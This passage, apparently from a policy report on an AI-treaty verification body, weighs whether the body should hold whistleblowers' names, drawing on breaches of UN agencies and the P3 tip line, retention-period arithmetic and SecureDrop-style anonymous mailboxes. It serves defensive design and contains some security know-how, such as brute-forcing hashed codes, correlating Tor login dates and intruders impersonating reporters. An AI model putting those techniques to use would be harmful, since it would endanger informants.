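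Carelessness made two of the break-ins easier, and perhaps a third, though in none of the cases did an organization simply leave a file on the open internet. The ICRC missed a fix for a critical flaw, and the UN let staff log in to Umoja with only a password. The possible third case is the WFP's. Bir (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower told The New Humanitarian that an "independent expert" had warned the WFP about weaknesses in its Gaza form two days before the breach. The warning reportedly went to the feedback channel for aid recipients, where staff may not have known what to do with it. The WFP has not confirmed this account. If it is true, the WFP had time to take the form offline, though two days is too short to repair most software.

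UN organizations also told the inspectors that human error was a significant source of weakness, citing examples such as wrongly configured systems and lost equipment. A well-run body can reduce this risk with training and money, but it can't make a government less interested in its files.

### Whether thieves have taken files on sources

Nobody has shown that any of these breaches gave an intruder a list of confidential informants. The known losses are records of athletes, job applicants, detainees, missing people and hungry families. Someone who favors keeping names could therefore argue that organizations protect their most sensitive files better than their recruitment databases, and that the table provides little evidence about the risk to whistleblowers.

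This could be true. The ICC surely guards its witness files more closely than ICAO guarded its old job applications. But the argument relies on the absence of reported thefts, and a theft of source files would tend to go unreported. The ICAO data became public because a criminal wanted to sell it, and the athletes' medical data because Fancy Bear wanted to embarrass people. An intelligence service that steals the names of people who informed on its government gains most if the victims don't know, because it can then watch the informants, feed them false information or arrest them later on an unrelated charge. So if somebody had copied a witness file from the UN human rights office in 2019, the public evidence would probably look the way it does now. Hackers are known to have taken the tips themselves from the private tip-line service P3 (see "Never collecting identities compared with deleting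 them").

Hackers can also expose a reporter without opening the file of names. The 2019 hackers controlled administrator accounts, which would have let them read the email of anyone in that part of the network. In a verification body, this would include investigators who write to each other about reports, assistants who book rooms and flights for meetings, and the security desk that logs visitors. Emails from any of them could narrow down who the reporter might be.

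### From a list of breaches to a rate

The table doesn't show how often international organizations have breaches, because it includes only organizations that had one. Calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable organizations that had no breach over the same period, which nobody publishes. Flores Callejas and colleagues found that not all UN organizations recorded incidents systematically, and those that did used different methods.

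The inspectors' own survey comes closest. Eleven organizations confirmed at least one major cyberattack that affected their operations "in the recent past", a period the inspectors did not define. The Joint Inspection Unit covers 28 organizations, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *Joint Inspection Unit*, and one did not take part, so the share is 11 out of 27, or 41%. If every organization has the same chance of a major attack each year, 41% implies the following rates.

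| Length of "the recent past" | Chance of a major attack in one year | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 97% |
| 5 years | 10% | 88% |
| 10 years | 5% | 65% |

The inspectors asked about the last five years elsewhere in the same survey, so the middle row is the most natural guess. Whichever row is right, states setting up a verification body that they expect to last for decades should plan for at least one major attack.

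The figures do not give the chance that someone will steal reporters' names, because a "major cyberattack" could be one that only knocked an organization's computers offline. If one major attack in four reached confidential files, an assumption with no data behind it, the lowest row would imply a chance of about 23% over 20 years that an intruder gets to such files. A body could argue for accepting that risk if names are very useful, but the risk is too high to accept without making that argument.

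There are also reasons to think that 11 is an undercount. Some organizations left major attacks out of their survey answers even though the attacks were already public. The inspectors suspected that organizations that depend on donors and must report on their performance are reluctant to admit weaknesses. They also thought that the number of undetected breaches was likely to be well above the number reported, and warned that intruders who get in by deceiving an employee can stay for years.

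However, the organizations rated most of the incidents as minor. A few rated the effect of data leaks or political damage as moderate, one or two as major, and none as severe. These ratings are reassuring only if the organizations knew what had been lost, and the UN's 2019 breach shows that an organization may not know. The inspectors were not reassured by the ratings and quoted a consensus among experts that past incidents are a poor guide to the seriousness of the threat.

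The average also hides large differences among the 27 organizations. The survey included the Universal Postal Union and the World Tourism Organization, which few intelligence services are likely to care about. A verification body would collect evidence that a powerful state had broken an agreement on a technology with military uses. The table includes the OPCW, WADA and the ICC only because they were attacked, so these cases can't be used to estimate a rate for such bodies. They do show that a government under investigation may target the investigator and, in WADA's case, the whistleblower personally. A verification body's risk is probably above the average, but there is no good way to calculate by how much.

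### Whether a new body could defend itself better

A new body would have some security advantages. UN organizations run software they bought or built over many years, some of it too old to receive security fixes. The new body could choose a few modern systems, require strong login checks from the first day and keep the reporting channel on computers with no connection to the rest of its network. Its staff would include people who know how to tamper with AI chips, and they might be better at security than most international civil servants. Flores Callejas and colleagues also found that organizations with politically sensitive data had generally started to strengthen their defenses earlier than others.

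The ICC may have improved its security. It found the 2025 attack through its own alert systems and contained it within days, though outsiders have only the court's word for this. ICAO, by contrast, lost its recruitment records after the inspectors had named it in 2021 as an organization that an earlier, highly visible attack had forced to strengthen its defenses. The later breach did not affect its aviation safety systems, so the extra protection may have gone to what ICAO considered most important. A verification body could do the same for its reporting channel, but it would have to correctly identify which systems hold identity data, and the email accounts of ordinary staff are easily forgotten.

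A new verification body may also be less separate from existing organizations than its founders intend. Many UN organizations share buildings, data centers and servers. An intruder who gets into one can move to another, and the traffic may look normal because it comes from a trusted partner. States in a hurry would probably put the new body in an existing UN office and use that office's computer services. The UN's shared computing center rated the security of the organizations it serves between average and weak. To keep the body separate, its founders would need to budget for its own systems at the start, when money and time are shortest.

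International law already obliges states not to interfere with an international organization's files. The UN's lawyers told the inspectors that the rules making UN archives inviolable cover emails and computer records as well as paper. Those rules did not prevent the breaches of 2019 and 2021, and the UN never publicly identified who was responsible for either. Organizations rarely try to identify attackers. Many officials told the inspectors that doing so takes far more resources than it is worth, and only about a third of the organizations report incidents to national police. The draft treaty's ban on disclosing whistleblowers' names would be hard to enforce for the same reasons.

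### How AI could change the rate

The survey answers date from 2020 and 2021, and AI systems have become much better at hacking since then. How much this raises the risk depends on what limited attackers before. For the ICRC breach, the limit was skill, as the ICRC believed that only a limited number of groups in the world could have hidden their programs as well as its attackers did. If an AI system can do this work, smaller governments and criminal groups could carry out attacks that used to require a large intelligence service.

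Attackers were also limited by speed. A published software fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and they have to write a working attack before their targets install the fix. An attacker who could do this in hours would have gained an advantage over an organization like the ICRC, which can't install every fix at once. AI could also change the trade in stolen passwords. Anyone who bought that $1,000 batch got dozens of logins for various organizations but had limited time to explore each network. With AI agents, a buyer could search all of the networks and sell anything interesting to a government.

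AI would also make fake emails more convincing. UN security staff were already reporting in 2020 that hackers were shifting from attacking computers to deceiving people. The hackers who attacked WADA sent emails linking to addresses such as wada-awa.org, which a careful reader might have recognized as fake. A language model can write a different email for each employee, in good French or Arabic, about a meeting the employee attended.

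A state with an excellent hacking service would gain less from AI, since it could already do most of these things, but it could attack more organizations at once and be more careful in each. Editing logs line by line takes patience, and Williams regarded it as the mark of the best teams. If AI makes it routine, fewer victims will notice the intrusion. The number of publicly known breaches could then stay flat or even fall while the actual number rises.

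Defenders can also use AI, for example to look for flaws in their own software or watch logs for odd behavior, and a small new body with little software could benefit a lot from this. But warnings only help an organization that acts on them quickly, and the ICRC did not install a fix that was already available. The states and companies with the most to hide from an AI verification body would also be those that develop the most advanced AI, and they might attack it with models that its staff can't yet buy. The rates in the table above are therefore probably too low for major attacks on such a body, even though they overstate how often major attacks have ended in the theft of confidential files.

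## Never collecting identities compared with deleting them

Premise 3 of the argument for holding no names is that only data the body never held is safe from theft. Privacy lawyers use a broader principle, data minimization, under which an organization should hold no more personal data than its task requires. An organization can follow this principle by never collecting a detail or by deleting it after use. Deletion is less restrictive, because investigators could still phone a whistleblower or check a staff badge in the first weeks. Whether deletion is good enough depends on how much risk remains when a body deletes data quickly and reliably.

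### What European law requires

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. Articles 16 to 18 contain its main rules on data.

Under Article 16, only authorized staff may learn who a reporter is, unless the reporter explicitly consents. The rule also covers any information that could indirectly reveal the identity, such as a job title or the date of a meeting. However, national or EU law can require the recipient to disclose a name for an investigation or a court case, including to protect the accused person's right to a defense. The authority must tell the reporter first, unless a warning would jeopardize the case.

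Under Article 17, recipients must not collect personal data that is "manifestly not relevant" to handling a report, and if they collect some by accident they must delete it without undue delay. This does little to limit the collection of names, because an investigator might always want to call the reporter back, so a name is rarely manifestly irrelevant.

Article 18, by contrast, requires employers and authorities to keep a record of every report, though for no longer than is "necessary and proportionate". The directive doesn't specify a number of years. Article 12 adds that authorities must store information durably so that they can investigate further later. When staff write up a meeting or a phone call, they must let the reporter correct the text and agree to it by signing. The signature protects the reporter against misquotation, but it also puts a name and a sample of handwriting in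 the file.

None of these rules would bind an AI verification body. The duties fall on EU member states, and the directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one, so the UN, the IAEA and the OPCW are outside it. The EU's own institutions follow a separate data protection regulation. The European Patent Office, an international organization outside the EU, says it handles reporters' data under its own data protection statement. If an EU country ran a national channel for the verification body, the directive would apply only where a violation of the AI agreement also broke an EU law the directive covers, and it doesn't override national laws on classified information. The verification body's founders would have to write their own rules. If they copied the directive, they would have to keep records, with no fixed date for destroying them.

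### How long organizations keep reports

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises large banks in the euro area and runs an online platform for reporting banks or national supervisors that break the rules. People can report without giving a name. The ECB keeps the personal data in a report for 15 years if the report is relevant to banking supervision, and for three months if it is not. Both periods start when the ECB closes the case. The ECB's privacy statement does not explain why it chose 15 years.

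This policy keeps the most sensitive names the longest. Someone who exposed real misconduct stays on file for 15 years, while the name of someone who wrote to the wrong office is deleted after a few months. The policy makes sense for an investigator, who may need a relevant report again. But a verification body that copied it would build a list of the people an accused government most wants to find.

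Other parts of the ECB's practice are better suited to a verification body. Staff delete personal data from the web platform once they have stored it in the internal case system. When they pass a report to colleagues or a national supervisor, they leave out the informant's personal data unless the informant agrees or a court orders otherwise.

Some organizations have no effective limit on how long they keep records. ICAO still had job applications more than eight years old when a thief took them, and a private tip line had records going back almost four decades.

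### The breach at P3 Global Intel

P3 Global Intel is a tip line service owned by the American company Navigate360. Its clients include police forces, schools, parts of the US military, and Crime Stoppers programs, which are nonprofits that take anonymous tips about crimes and pass them to the police. P3 promised clients in its sales material that "each tipster's identity will remain anonymous at all times". In March 2026 it emerged that hackers had copied its data and given it to an American news site and to DDoSecrets, a nonprofit that archives leaks. According to Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack*, the copy contains more than 8.3 million records dated from February 1987 to November 2025.

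The journalists at Straight Arrow News had the records and could check some of them. They found personal data about tipsters throughout, along with chats between tipsters and officials, some of which explained where to collect a cash reward. P3 gave each tipster an ID number and a password for checking on the tip later, and the journalists found these in plain text. A well-designed system stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that lets the computer check the password without being able to display it. The journalists also contacted people who appeared in the data, and one man confirmed that he had sent a tip to police in California in 2023. Other outlets had less evidence. Langreo and Prothero (2026), in *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App*, wrote on March 20 that they could not independently verify the hackers' claims.

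Some claims about the breach come only from the hackers. TechRepublic's *Millions of Anonymous Student and Crime Tips Exposed in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports their claim to have taken about 93 gigabytes and exploited several security flaws, including the company's failure to use encryption it claimed to have. The plain-text passwords make the hackers' claim about encryption more believable, but they don't show how the hackers got in.

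The hackers also showed Straight Arrow News an internal P3 page about an optional feature called "Session Information Disclosure", which was off by default. If a client switched it on, P3 recorded technical details of each visit, including the network address, and kept them for up to 90 days. The client could formally request them in cases of serious misuse, such as a threat to someone's life. If the page is genuine, it shows that the feature existed but not which clients used it, and a tipster couldn't have known either.

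In March 2026 Navigate360's chief executive said that the company had not confirmed that anyone had accessed or misused sensitive information. In April US senators Margaret Hassan and Jim Banks asked whether the company stored identifying data with its tips, in a letter published by Hassan's office (2026). On October 23 Navigate360 (2026) confirmed that an intruder had copied data between November 21, 2025 and March 5, 2026. The company had noticed suspicious activity on about March 18, almost two weeks after the copying ended. It said that the files might include names, addresses and Social Security numbers, and that it had no evidence of misuse for fraud or identity theft. That reassurance doesn't address what tipsters have most reason to fear, that the people they reported will find out.

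The Toronto branch of Crime Stoppers received identifying details it never asked for, because tipsters sometimes included them to explain what they had seen. Staff removed these details before sending a tip to investigators, but the software company kept the originals on P3, and the hackers took some of them, according to CityNews' *Toronto Crime Stoppers suspends accepting tips following massive data breach* (2026).

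Global News' *Why some Canadian police are still promoting Crime Stoppers despite breach* (2026) reported that the hackers took 176,859 Toronto tips from January 2022 to November 2025, of which 12,392, or 7%, may contain personal information. Navigate360 also supplied a list of 14,973 names but did not make clear whose they were. Some will be those of people the tips accused, so the share of tipsters who named themselves could be well below 7%. Even so, a verification body should expect some reporters to sign a form that has no space for a name, and it would need staff or software to catch these names before the reports are stored.

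Quick deletion would have prevented most of the loss. If Toronto's tips arrived at a steady rate, about 45,000 came in each year, and a 90-day limit on keeping them would have left about 11,000 for the hackers to copy, 94% fewer than without the limit.

The Toronto program also had trouble finding out what it had lost. Navigate360 first told it that its data was safe and then, in June, that it was not. Ghobrial (2026) reported in *Crime Stoppers cyber breach may identify anonymous tipsters on dark web* that the national association still didn't know in June whether the breach had exposed tipsters' personal information. By October 21 the Toronto program still had not seen the text of the stolen tips, and it stopped taking new ones. According to The Canadian Press' *Intake of Crime Stoppers tips in Toronto, surrounding areas paused* (2026), police in Toronto and two neighboring regions also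 suspended their use of Crime Stoppers. A verification body that lost its files might also have to close its channel, perhaps while a violation was under way.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation on October 27 (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner opens investigation into Crime Stoppers data breach*, 2026). It covers the company, because federal privacy law generally doesn't apply to nonprofits such as Crime Stoppers, according to NetNewsLedger's *Crime Stoppers chapters advised to use phone-only tips after P3 breach* (2026). British Columbia's law does cover them, and the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC (2026) is investigating the province's Crime Stoppers society. An AI verification body would have no such regulator unless its founders created one.

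### How many reporters a breach would expose

An intruder can take the names that are already on file on the day of the break-in and the names that arrive before anyone removes the intruder. How many are on file depends on the retention period, meaning how long the body keeps a name before deleting it. How many arrive afterwards depends on the dwell time, meaning how long the intruder stays. This gives a simple formula:

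Reporters exposed per breach = reporters a year × (retention period + dwell time, both in years)

Multiplying the result by the yearly chance of a breach gives the expected number of exposures a year. Suppose 40 people a year report to the body and all give their names, the dwell time is 124 days (0.34 years), as in the UN's 2021 breach, and the chance of a breach is 5% a year. With 15-year retention, a breach exposes 40 × (15 + 0.34) = 614 people, so the expected number of exposures is 5% of 614, or about 31 a year.

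| Retention period | Reporters exposed per breach | Expected exposures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 614 | 31 |
| 1 year | 54 | 2.7 |
| 90 days | 23 | 1.2 |
| None, the body deletes each name at once | 14 | 0.7 |

Deletion provides most of the benefit of never collecting names. Cutting the retention period from 15 years to 90 days removes 96% of the expected exposures. Immediate deletion still leaves 0.7 expected exposures a year, because an intruder who is watching sees each name as it arrives. Only never collecting names removes this remainder. So premise 3 is true as worded, but it describes a small part of the total risk for any body that would otherwise keep names for years.

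Deleting identities still leaves some people exposed. At a 5% chance of a breach each year, the body should expect one breach in 20 years. That breach would expose about 23 people under the 90-day rule and about 14 under immediate deletion. All of them would have reported within the past few months, so many of their cases would still be open and the accused government would be looking for them.

The table depends on several guesses. The 5% is the lowest of the yearly rates for major attacks in the section on past breaches, and not every major attack reaches confidential files. If only one in four did, every number in the last column would fall to a quarter of its value. A government's interest in the files could push the rate up. Neither change would affect how the rows compare. The top row, for 15-year retention, would take time to reach 31 expected exposures a year, because a new body has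 no old names to lose. After five years, the figure would be about 11. Exposing old names may also do less harm than exposing new ones, since some of those people will have retired or left the country, though their relatives may still live there.

Dwell time matters more once the body deletes names quickly. With immediate deletion, finding intruders within 30 days would cut expected exposures from 0.7 to 0.2 a year. If an intruder went unnoticed for two years, there would be 4 a year, more than the table shows for one-year retention. A body that collects names should therefore spend heavily on detecting intruders.

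Never collecting names doesn't entirely protect reporters from an intruder who keeps access to the system, either. An intruder who controls the server that receives reports could start recording network addresses, even if the body had chosen not to. P3's optional feature shows that the software for this may already be in place, so the intruder would only have to switch it on. The body could leave such a feature out of its software, and reporters who use Tor would still hide their addresses if an intruder added it.

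The expected number of exposures also depends on when the retention period starts. If the body deleted names three months after closing a case, as the ECB does for less relevant reports, and cases took two years, it would hold names for two years and three months. It could then expect about 5 exposures a year, compared with 1.2 if it deleted names 90 days after the report. But a limit counted from the date of the report would force the body to delete names while it was still investigating.

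### Whether better security would be enough

Defenders of keeping names could reply that P3 was badly run. Mailyn Fidler, a law professor, told Straight Arrow News that if the hackers' account is true, the company's security was substantially subpar. A verification body could encrypt its files, keep them on a separate network and hire better staff. If those measures worked, it could keep names for as long as investigators wanted them.

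Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. The ECB uses it to stop the outside company that runs its reporting platform from reading what people submit. But it did not protect the ICRC's files from hackers who posed as legitimate users, and it would not protect whistleblowers' identities from an intruder who controlled a case officer's account.

The body could limit the damage by letting each officer open only their own cases. If eight officers had equal shares, one stolen account would expose 77 of the 614 people. But a system administrator's account might still give access to everything, and supervisors usually want to see all the cases. The body could also set an alarm for anyone who opens many files at once, but an intruder who stayed for 124 days could open all 614 without triggering it by opening five a day, which would look like ordinary work.

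Keeping the names on a computer that never connects to a network is a much better defense, but the names still have to get in and out. If a reporter sends their name through an online form, an intruder can copy it there. Software on the reporter's own device could encrypt the report so that only the offline computer can read it, which would protect reports already waiting on the server. But when an officer needs to call the reporter, the phone number has to leave the offline computer, and it may end up in a calendar or a travel booking. Splitting the decryption key among several holders would make it harder for an employee to steal names (see "Letting someone else hold the identity").

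Under the formula, a body that kept names for 15 years would need to cut its yearly chance of a breach by a factor of 26, from 5% to about 0.2%, to match the 1.2 exposures a year of a body with ordinary security and a 90-day limit. That would mean about one breach every 500 years. An excellent offline system might achieve this, but nobody could confirm it, because 50 years without a known breach would also be consistent with a much higher rate. If better security halves the chance of a breach, it halves every number in the last column, so a body with good security still gains from deleting names.

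### Copies that survive deletion

The formula assumes that deletion removes every copy of a name. But organizations regularly back up their systems so that they can recover from a fire or an attack, and a name deleted from the case file may survive in a backup. If the body deleted names after 90 days but kept backups for another year, it would in effect hold names for 455 days. Expected exposures would rise from 1.2 to 3.2 a year, more than if the body had a one-year limit and no backups.

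The body can encrypt each reporter's details with a separate key and destroy that key when the details are due for deletion, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. This works only if the keys never enter the backups, and it doesn't protect a name that someone has read and typed into an email.

Ordinary work can also create copies. The ECB may use the European Commission's automatic translation and summary services. A verification body would receive reports in many languages, and each translation tool outside its own systems could leave another copy. It would need translation software that runs on its own computers, or translators it trusts as much as its case officers.

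Once the body gives a government a copy of a whistleblower's identity, it can no longer delete that copy. National supervisors can get an informant's personal data from the ECB if the informant has agreed in advance and the ECB accepts their reasons. Other authorities and international organizations with cooperation agreements may also request personal data from whistleblowing files, subject to EU rules on sending data abroad. A verification body would face stronger pressure to share because its members are states. An accused state would say that it can't answer an allegation without knowing where it came from, and it could cite the directive's exception for the rights of the defense as a respectable precedent. International organizations usually have immunity from national courts, but the members could write such an exception into the agreement. A body that never had the name could not be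 made to hand it over, whereas a deletion rule would protect the name only if the demand came after the deadline, and demands are most likely while a case is open.

Reporters would also have to take the deletion on trust, because nobody can prove that no copy exists. The body could make its promise more believable by letting outside auditors submit fake reports with invented names, then search the case system, backups and staff email for those names after the deadline. It is easier to check that a body never collects names. It could publish the code of its reporting form, and auditors could send test reports and look at what the server stored. P3's clients could have used such a test to find out what the company kept.

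### What deletion costs

Deletion can prevent investigators from connecting reports. Suppose an electrician reports unusual power cables at a warehouse, and three years later a customs clerk reports missing AI chips in a shipment to the same town. Neither report proves much alone. Under the European directive, member states may let authorities close a report that adds nothing new to an earlier one, which authorities can do only if they can look back at earlier reports. To connect the two reports, investigators need the place, the date and the allegation, but rarely the names. The body could delete the names and keep an extract of the facts, although the extract would still help anyone who stole it narrow down who made the report.

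Names would show whether two reports about the same site came from one person or from two witnesses, which would be much better evidence. They would also reveal someone who repeatedly makes false allegations. A code that stays the same across a person's reports would serve both purposes if people used it consistently, but a malicious reporter could ask for a new one.

Deletion and anonymity also make it harder to warn people after a breach. Navigate360's clients included a school safety tip line in Nevada, and IBTimes UK's *Nevada Demands Answers From Navigate360 After Hack* (2026) describes how the breach complicated notifying those affected while officials tried to protect the anonymity of students and families. If a verification body held no names, stolen reports could still identify some reporters, and the body would have no contact details for warning them. It would have fewer people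 to warn, though, because the thief would get no list of names.

The most serious drawback arises when an accused state appeals against an inspection or a finding, because the body would then have to show what it relied on. It could point to any undeclared chips that inspectors found, but if it had acted on testimony alone, it would need the testimony, and possibly the witness, for as long as an appeal was possible. The agreement could set a short deadline for appeals, such as six months after a finding, and the body could delete the witness's name when the deadline passed.

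Reporters may need a record too. Under the directive, someone who reported anonymously and is later identified still qualifies for protection against retaliation, and the draft treaty discussed earlier would offer reporters asylum. To get either, the person may have to show that they made the report, perhaps years later, and a body that had deleted everything couldn't confirm it. Without keeping names, the body could give each reporter a long random code as a receipt and store only the code's hash. The reporter could later present the code to prove that they had made the report, and a thief who stole the hashes wouldn't learn anyone's name. The reporter would have to memorize the code or hide it where a police search wouldn't find it, and someone who lost it would lose the proof.

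## Contacting a reporter again without knowing the name

Premise 4 of the argument for holding no names is that the verification body can do its work without them. One reason investigators might want a name is to call the reporter with another question. A coded mailbox can replace that call for many reporters, because it lets them contact the body again without saying who they are.

### Why one report is rarely enough

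Suppose the report about clusters 4 and 5 had said only that "two clusters" missing from the state's declaration ran in February. Inspectors would need to know which clusters, in which building, and whether the reporter saw them running or heard about it from a colleague. Reporters leave out such details because they don't know what inspectors need, or because they fear the details would identify them.

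The agency could waste inspections on vague reports. Under the draft treaty, it could make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless its Executive Council changed the limit. The Council could ask governments for more information before voting on an inspection, but asking the accused government would warn it.

A form with set fields would prevent some gaps, and staff could ask follow-up questions while the reporter is still logged in. But some questions would come up only later. If the state replied that clusters 4 and 5 had been down for repairs in February and produced maintenance logs, the reporter might be the only person willing to say whether the logs were genuine.

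### How a coded mailbox works

Dozens of news organizations, including the New York Times and the Associated Press, use a program called SecureDrop to receive documents from anonymous sources. A verification body could follow the same procedure:

1. The reporter opens the body's reporting page through Tor, on a device the employer doesn't control, and sends a report.
2. The server generates a random code and shows it to the reporter. In SecureDrop the code is seven words long.
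3. The server stores the encrypted report and a hash of the code. Case officers see the report under an alias, which in SecureDrop's *Communicating with Sources* is a two-word pseudonym.
4. A case officer writes a question. The server holds it, because it has no address to send it to.
5. The reporter returns and types in the code. The server hashes what the reporter typed, compares the result with the stored hash, and shows the question if they match. The reporter answers and then deletes the question, as SecureDrop's *After You Submit* advises, so that anyone who later learns the code can't read it.

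A checkmark appears next to the question on the officer's screen after the reporter deletes it, according to SecureDrop's *Using the Journalist Workstation*. Until then, the officer can't tell whether anyone has read the question.

This procedure produces a pseudonymous report, and the body never needs a name, phone number or email address.

### What three existing systems store

GlobaLeaks is free whistleblowing software that organizations can run themselves. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025.

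| System | How the reporter returns | What the server stores | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | Seven-word code | Hash of the code, encrypted messages and files, date of last activity | Each organization decides |
| GlobaLeaks | 16-digit receipt | Hash of the receipt, encrypted reports, no network addresses | Each organization decides |
| EU AI Office tool | Secure inbox | Encrypted reports | The Commission's page on the tool gives no period |

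SecureDrop's developers recommend deleting conversations regularly. Staff can delete only the messages, so the source can still log in and receive new questions, or delete the whole account, which ends contact for good. Deleting only the messages suits a verification body with an open case, though it also erases any question the reporter hasn't read yet.

GlobaLeaks chose 16 digits because they look like a phone number and are therefore easier to hide, according to its *Application Security*. The disguise is weak, since international phone numbers have at most 15 digits and anyone can read why GlobaLeaks chose the format. But digits work in every language.

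A hash protects a short code only if it is slow to compute. A thief who steals the hashes can try every possible code, hash each one and look for a match. There are 10 quadrillion codes of 16 digits. A graphics card that computed 10 billion simple hashes a second would get through them all in about 12 days. With a deliberately slow function, such as the scrypt function that SecureDrop uses, the same card might manage 1,000 a second and need more than 300,000 years. Even this is much better protection than P3 gave its tipsters, whose passwords it stored in plain text. *(A slow hash costs an honest reporter a fraction of a second at login.)*

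GlobaLeaks also has an optional feature that lets an organization recover data when a staff member loses a password. Its *Encryption protocol* warns that administrators who hold these recovery keys could get into other users' accounts. A verification body should leave the feature off, because an intruder who took over such an administrator's account could open every report.

The AI Office's tool is the closest existing model for an AI reporting channel. The European Commission says that people with a professional connection to an AI provider can report anonymously in any EU language, then use the inbox to follow the case and answer questions. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional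 cases.

According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, was positive about the channel but said it could not verify the protections in practice. AIWI is not fully independent, because it had given the AI Office limited input on the policies.

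The AI Office has a separate complaint channel for companies that build products on someone else's AI model, and it keeps those complaints for 10 years after closing the file, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Complainants must give a name, and the accused provider can get access to the file to defend itself. The 10-year rule does not cover the anonymous tool, but it shows what the office considers a normal retention period.

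An outside company may run the whistleblower tool. PPC Land found a copyright notice from EQS Group, which sells compliance software, on the AI Office's general complaints tool. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives an address for the whistleblower tool that is not on the Commission's site. If a vendor holds the reports, the safety of those reports depends on the vendor as well as the office, as it did for P3's clients.

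### How a mailbox can fail

SecureDrop can't reset a lost code, because the code is its only way to recognize a reporter. A reporter who forgets the code can open a new mailbox and repeat details from the first report, but an intruder who had read that report could do the same. SecureDrop's developers suggest writing the code down at first, memorizing it gradually and then destroying the paper.

A case officer's question waits on the server until the reporter next logs in, which may be never. The reporter may have lost interest, lost the login code or gone to prison, and the case officer can't tell which. The body can make an answer more likely by giving a date for its next reply when the reporter first writes, so that the reporter will probably need to return only once.

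Logging in again can also expose the reporter. Suppose 20 of the developer's 400 employees use Tor on any given day, and a government compares its internet records with login dates stolen from the mailbox. The first date narrows the list to the reporter and 19 others. If those 19 use Tor on random days, each has a 5% chance of having used it on the second date too, so only about one of them would remain. A third date would usually rule out that person as well. In practice, some people use Tor every day and would stay on the list. The body should still avoid storing login dates, including the date of last activity that SecureDrop's inbox displays.

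SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version of the software, lists what someone can do with a code found on paper or a device. They can show that its owner visited the site, but not that the owner submitted anything. They can also read replies that the source hasn't deleted and write to the journalist as the source. A court might care whether the owner submitted anything, but a government hunting for an informant probably wouldn't.

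The hash protects stored codes, but in the design that the threat model describes, the server sees the code itself whenever a reporter logs in. An intruder who controls the server can collect these codes and use them to send false answers while posing as the reporter. If the real clusters were in building 2, the intruder could write "building 7", and the body would use up one of its 20 inspections on the wrong building.

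An intruder who took over a case officer's account could do more harm by asking reporters questions in the body's name. A reporter who trusts the mailbox might answer "Who else was at the meeting?" The body could publish a rule that it never asks reporters who they are. It could also sign each question with a key that it keeps offline, so that software on the reporter's device could reject fakes. But reporters would need a safe way to get that software, and a police search could also find it.

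**Reporters who can't log in safely.** SecureDrop's threat model assumes that the source's computer is free of malware. Baker and colleagues expect a cheating state to hack and film AI engineers, so those engineers could not rely on SecureDrop, and better mailbox software would not help them.

### Visits to a secured building

Baker and colleagues propose that these employees make regular visits of equal length to a secured building, so that the state cannot tell from the visits who reported. Someone with nothing to report can sit there until the time is up.

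The visits also let investigators contact a reporter again, since the reporter will be back in the next round. With four visits a year, though, a question that occurs to an investigator between rounds waits about six weeks on average. The question may also leak. Baker and colleagues suggest that the state and the body agree on what the body may ask, so that employees can tell the state if the body presses them for trade secrets. The state would then hear about some of the questions. If investigators asked only one visitor about cluster 4 and that visitor's employer found out, it would know whom to suspect. Asking every visitor the same question would hide the reporter but show the state what the body suspects.

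The cost of the visits depends mostly on the number of employees. If each employee makes four half-hour visits a year and an interviewer works 1,600 hours, a developer with 400 staff would need 800 hours of interviews, or half of one interviewer's year. The chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider AWS each have about 100,000 employees, according to Baker and colleagues. Covering one such company would take 200,000 hours a year, or 125 full-time interviewers, plus buildings, guards and interpreters. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit visits mainly to the most relevant staff, and they accept that this reduces coverage.

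The visits would miss many people who could know about a hidden data center. A state that denies the site exists won't send its builders and guards. Baker and colleagues reply that if the state sends an incomplete group or impostors, members of the group could report the deception. That works if some of them know who is missing, but a state could keep the staff of the hidden site entirely separate. Visits also miss people who have quit or been fired, who may be the most willing to talk. Many of them are under lighter surveillance, so the mailbox would suit them better.

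The visits hide reporters from the state, but the body would still know who they are unless it separates the identity check from the report. Guards at the door would check identities against the staff list. Each visitor would then go alone into a booth with a computer, where they could write a report or enter a code from an earlier visit. Someone who stole the files would learn that 400 people visited and that one of them wrote about cluster 4, though the report's content could still narrow down who wrote it.

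A state could also question employees when they return, or threaten them all beforehand. Equal visits hide which employee talked but don't make employees feel safe enough to do so.

### Warning reporters after a breach

A body that doesn't know reporters' names can still warn them after a breach by publishing a notice and leaving messages in their mailboxes. The Intercept's *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017) describes a news site that did both with one public article. Engineers had found a three-year-old flaw in SecureDrop's installer, which failed to check that three software packages were genuine. An attacker could have exploited the flaw only for seconds, while a news organization was first installing the system, and nobody found evidence that anyone had.

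The Intercept shut down its servers, installed SecureDrop on new hardware and restored the old accounts. It then published the new address and told existing sources to log in with their old codes, make contact, and open new accounts. The old code let sources prove they were the same people the reporters had been talking to, and the new account protected them if someone had copied the old code. An attacker with an old code could have followed the same instructions, so this method works best when the codes are unlikely to have been stolen.

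How soon reporters see a warning depends on how often they check the mailbox. Someone who checks once a month would see a message after 15 days on average, close to the 17 days that the World Food Programme took to warn aid recipients in Gaza. Checking weekly would cut the average to three or four days but leave more traces. The body could reduce the need for frequent checks by posting breach notices on its public website. Many employees of an AI developer would have reason to read that site, so a visit would not look suspicious, and reporters would need to log in to the mailbox only if they saw a notice.

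A body that knows its reporters' names could warn them within hours. But the accused government may monitor phone calls, and a sudden call from the verification body could expose someone the thief had not yet found. Knowing names helps here only if the body has also arranged a safe way to reach people.

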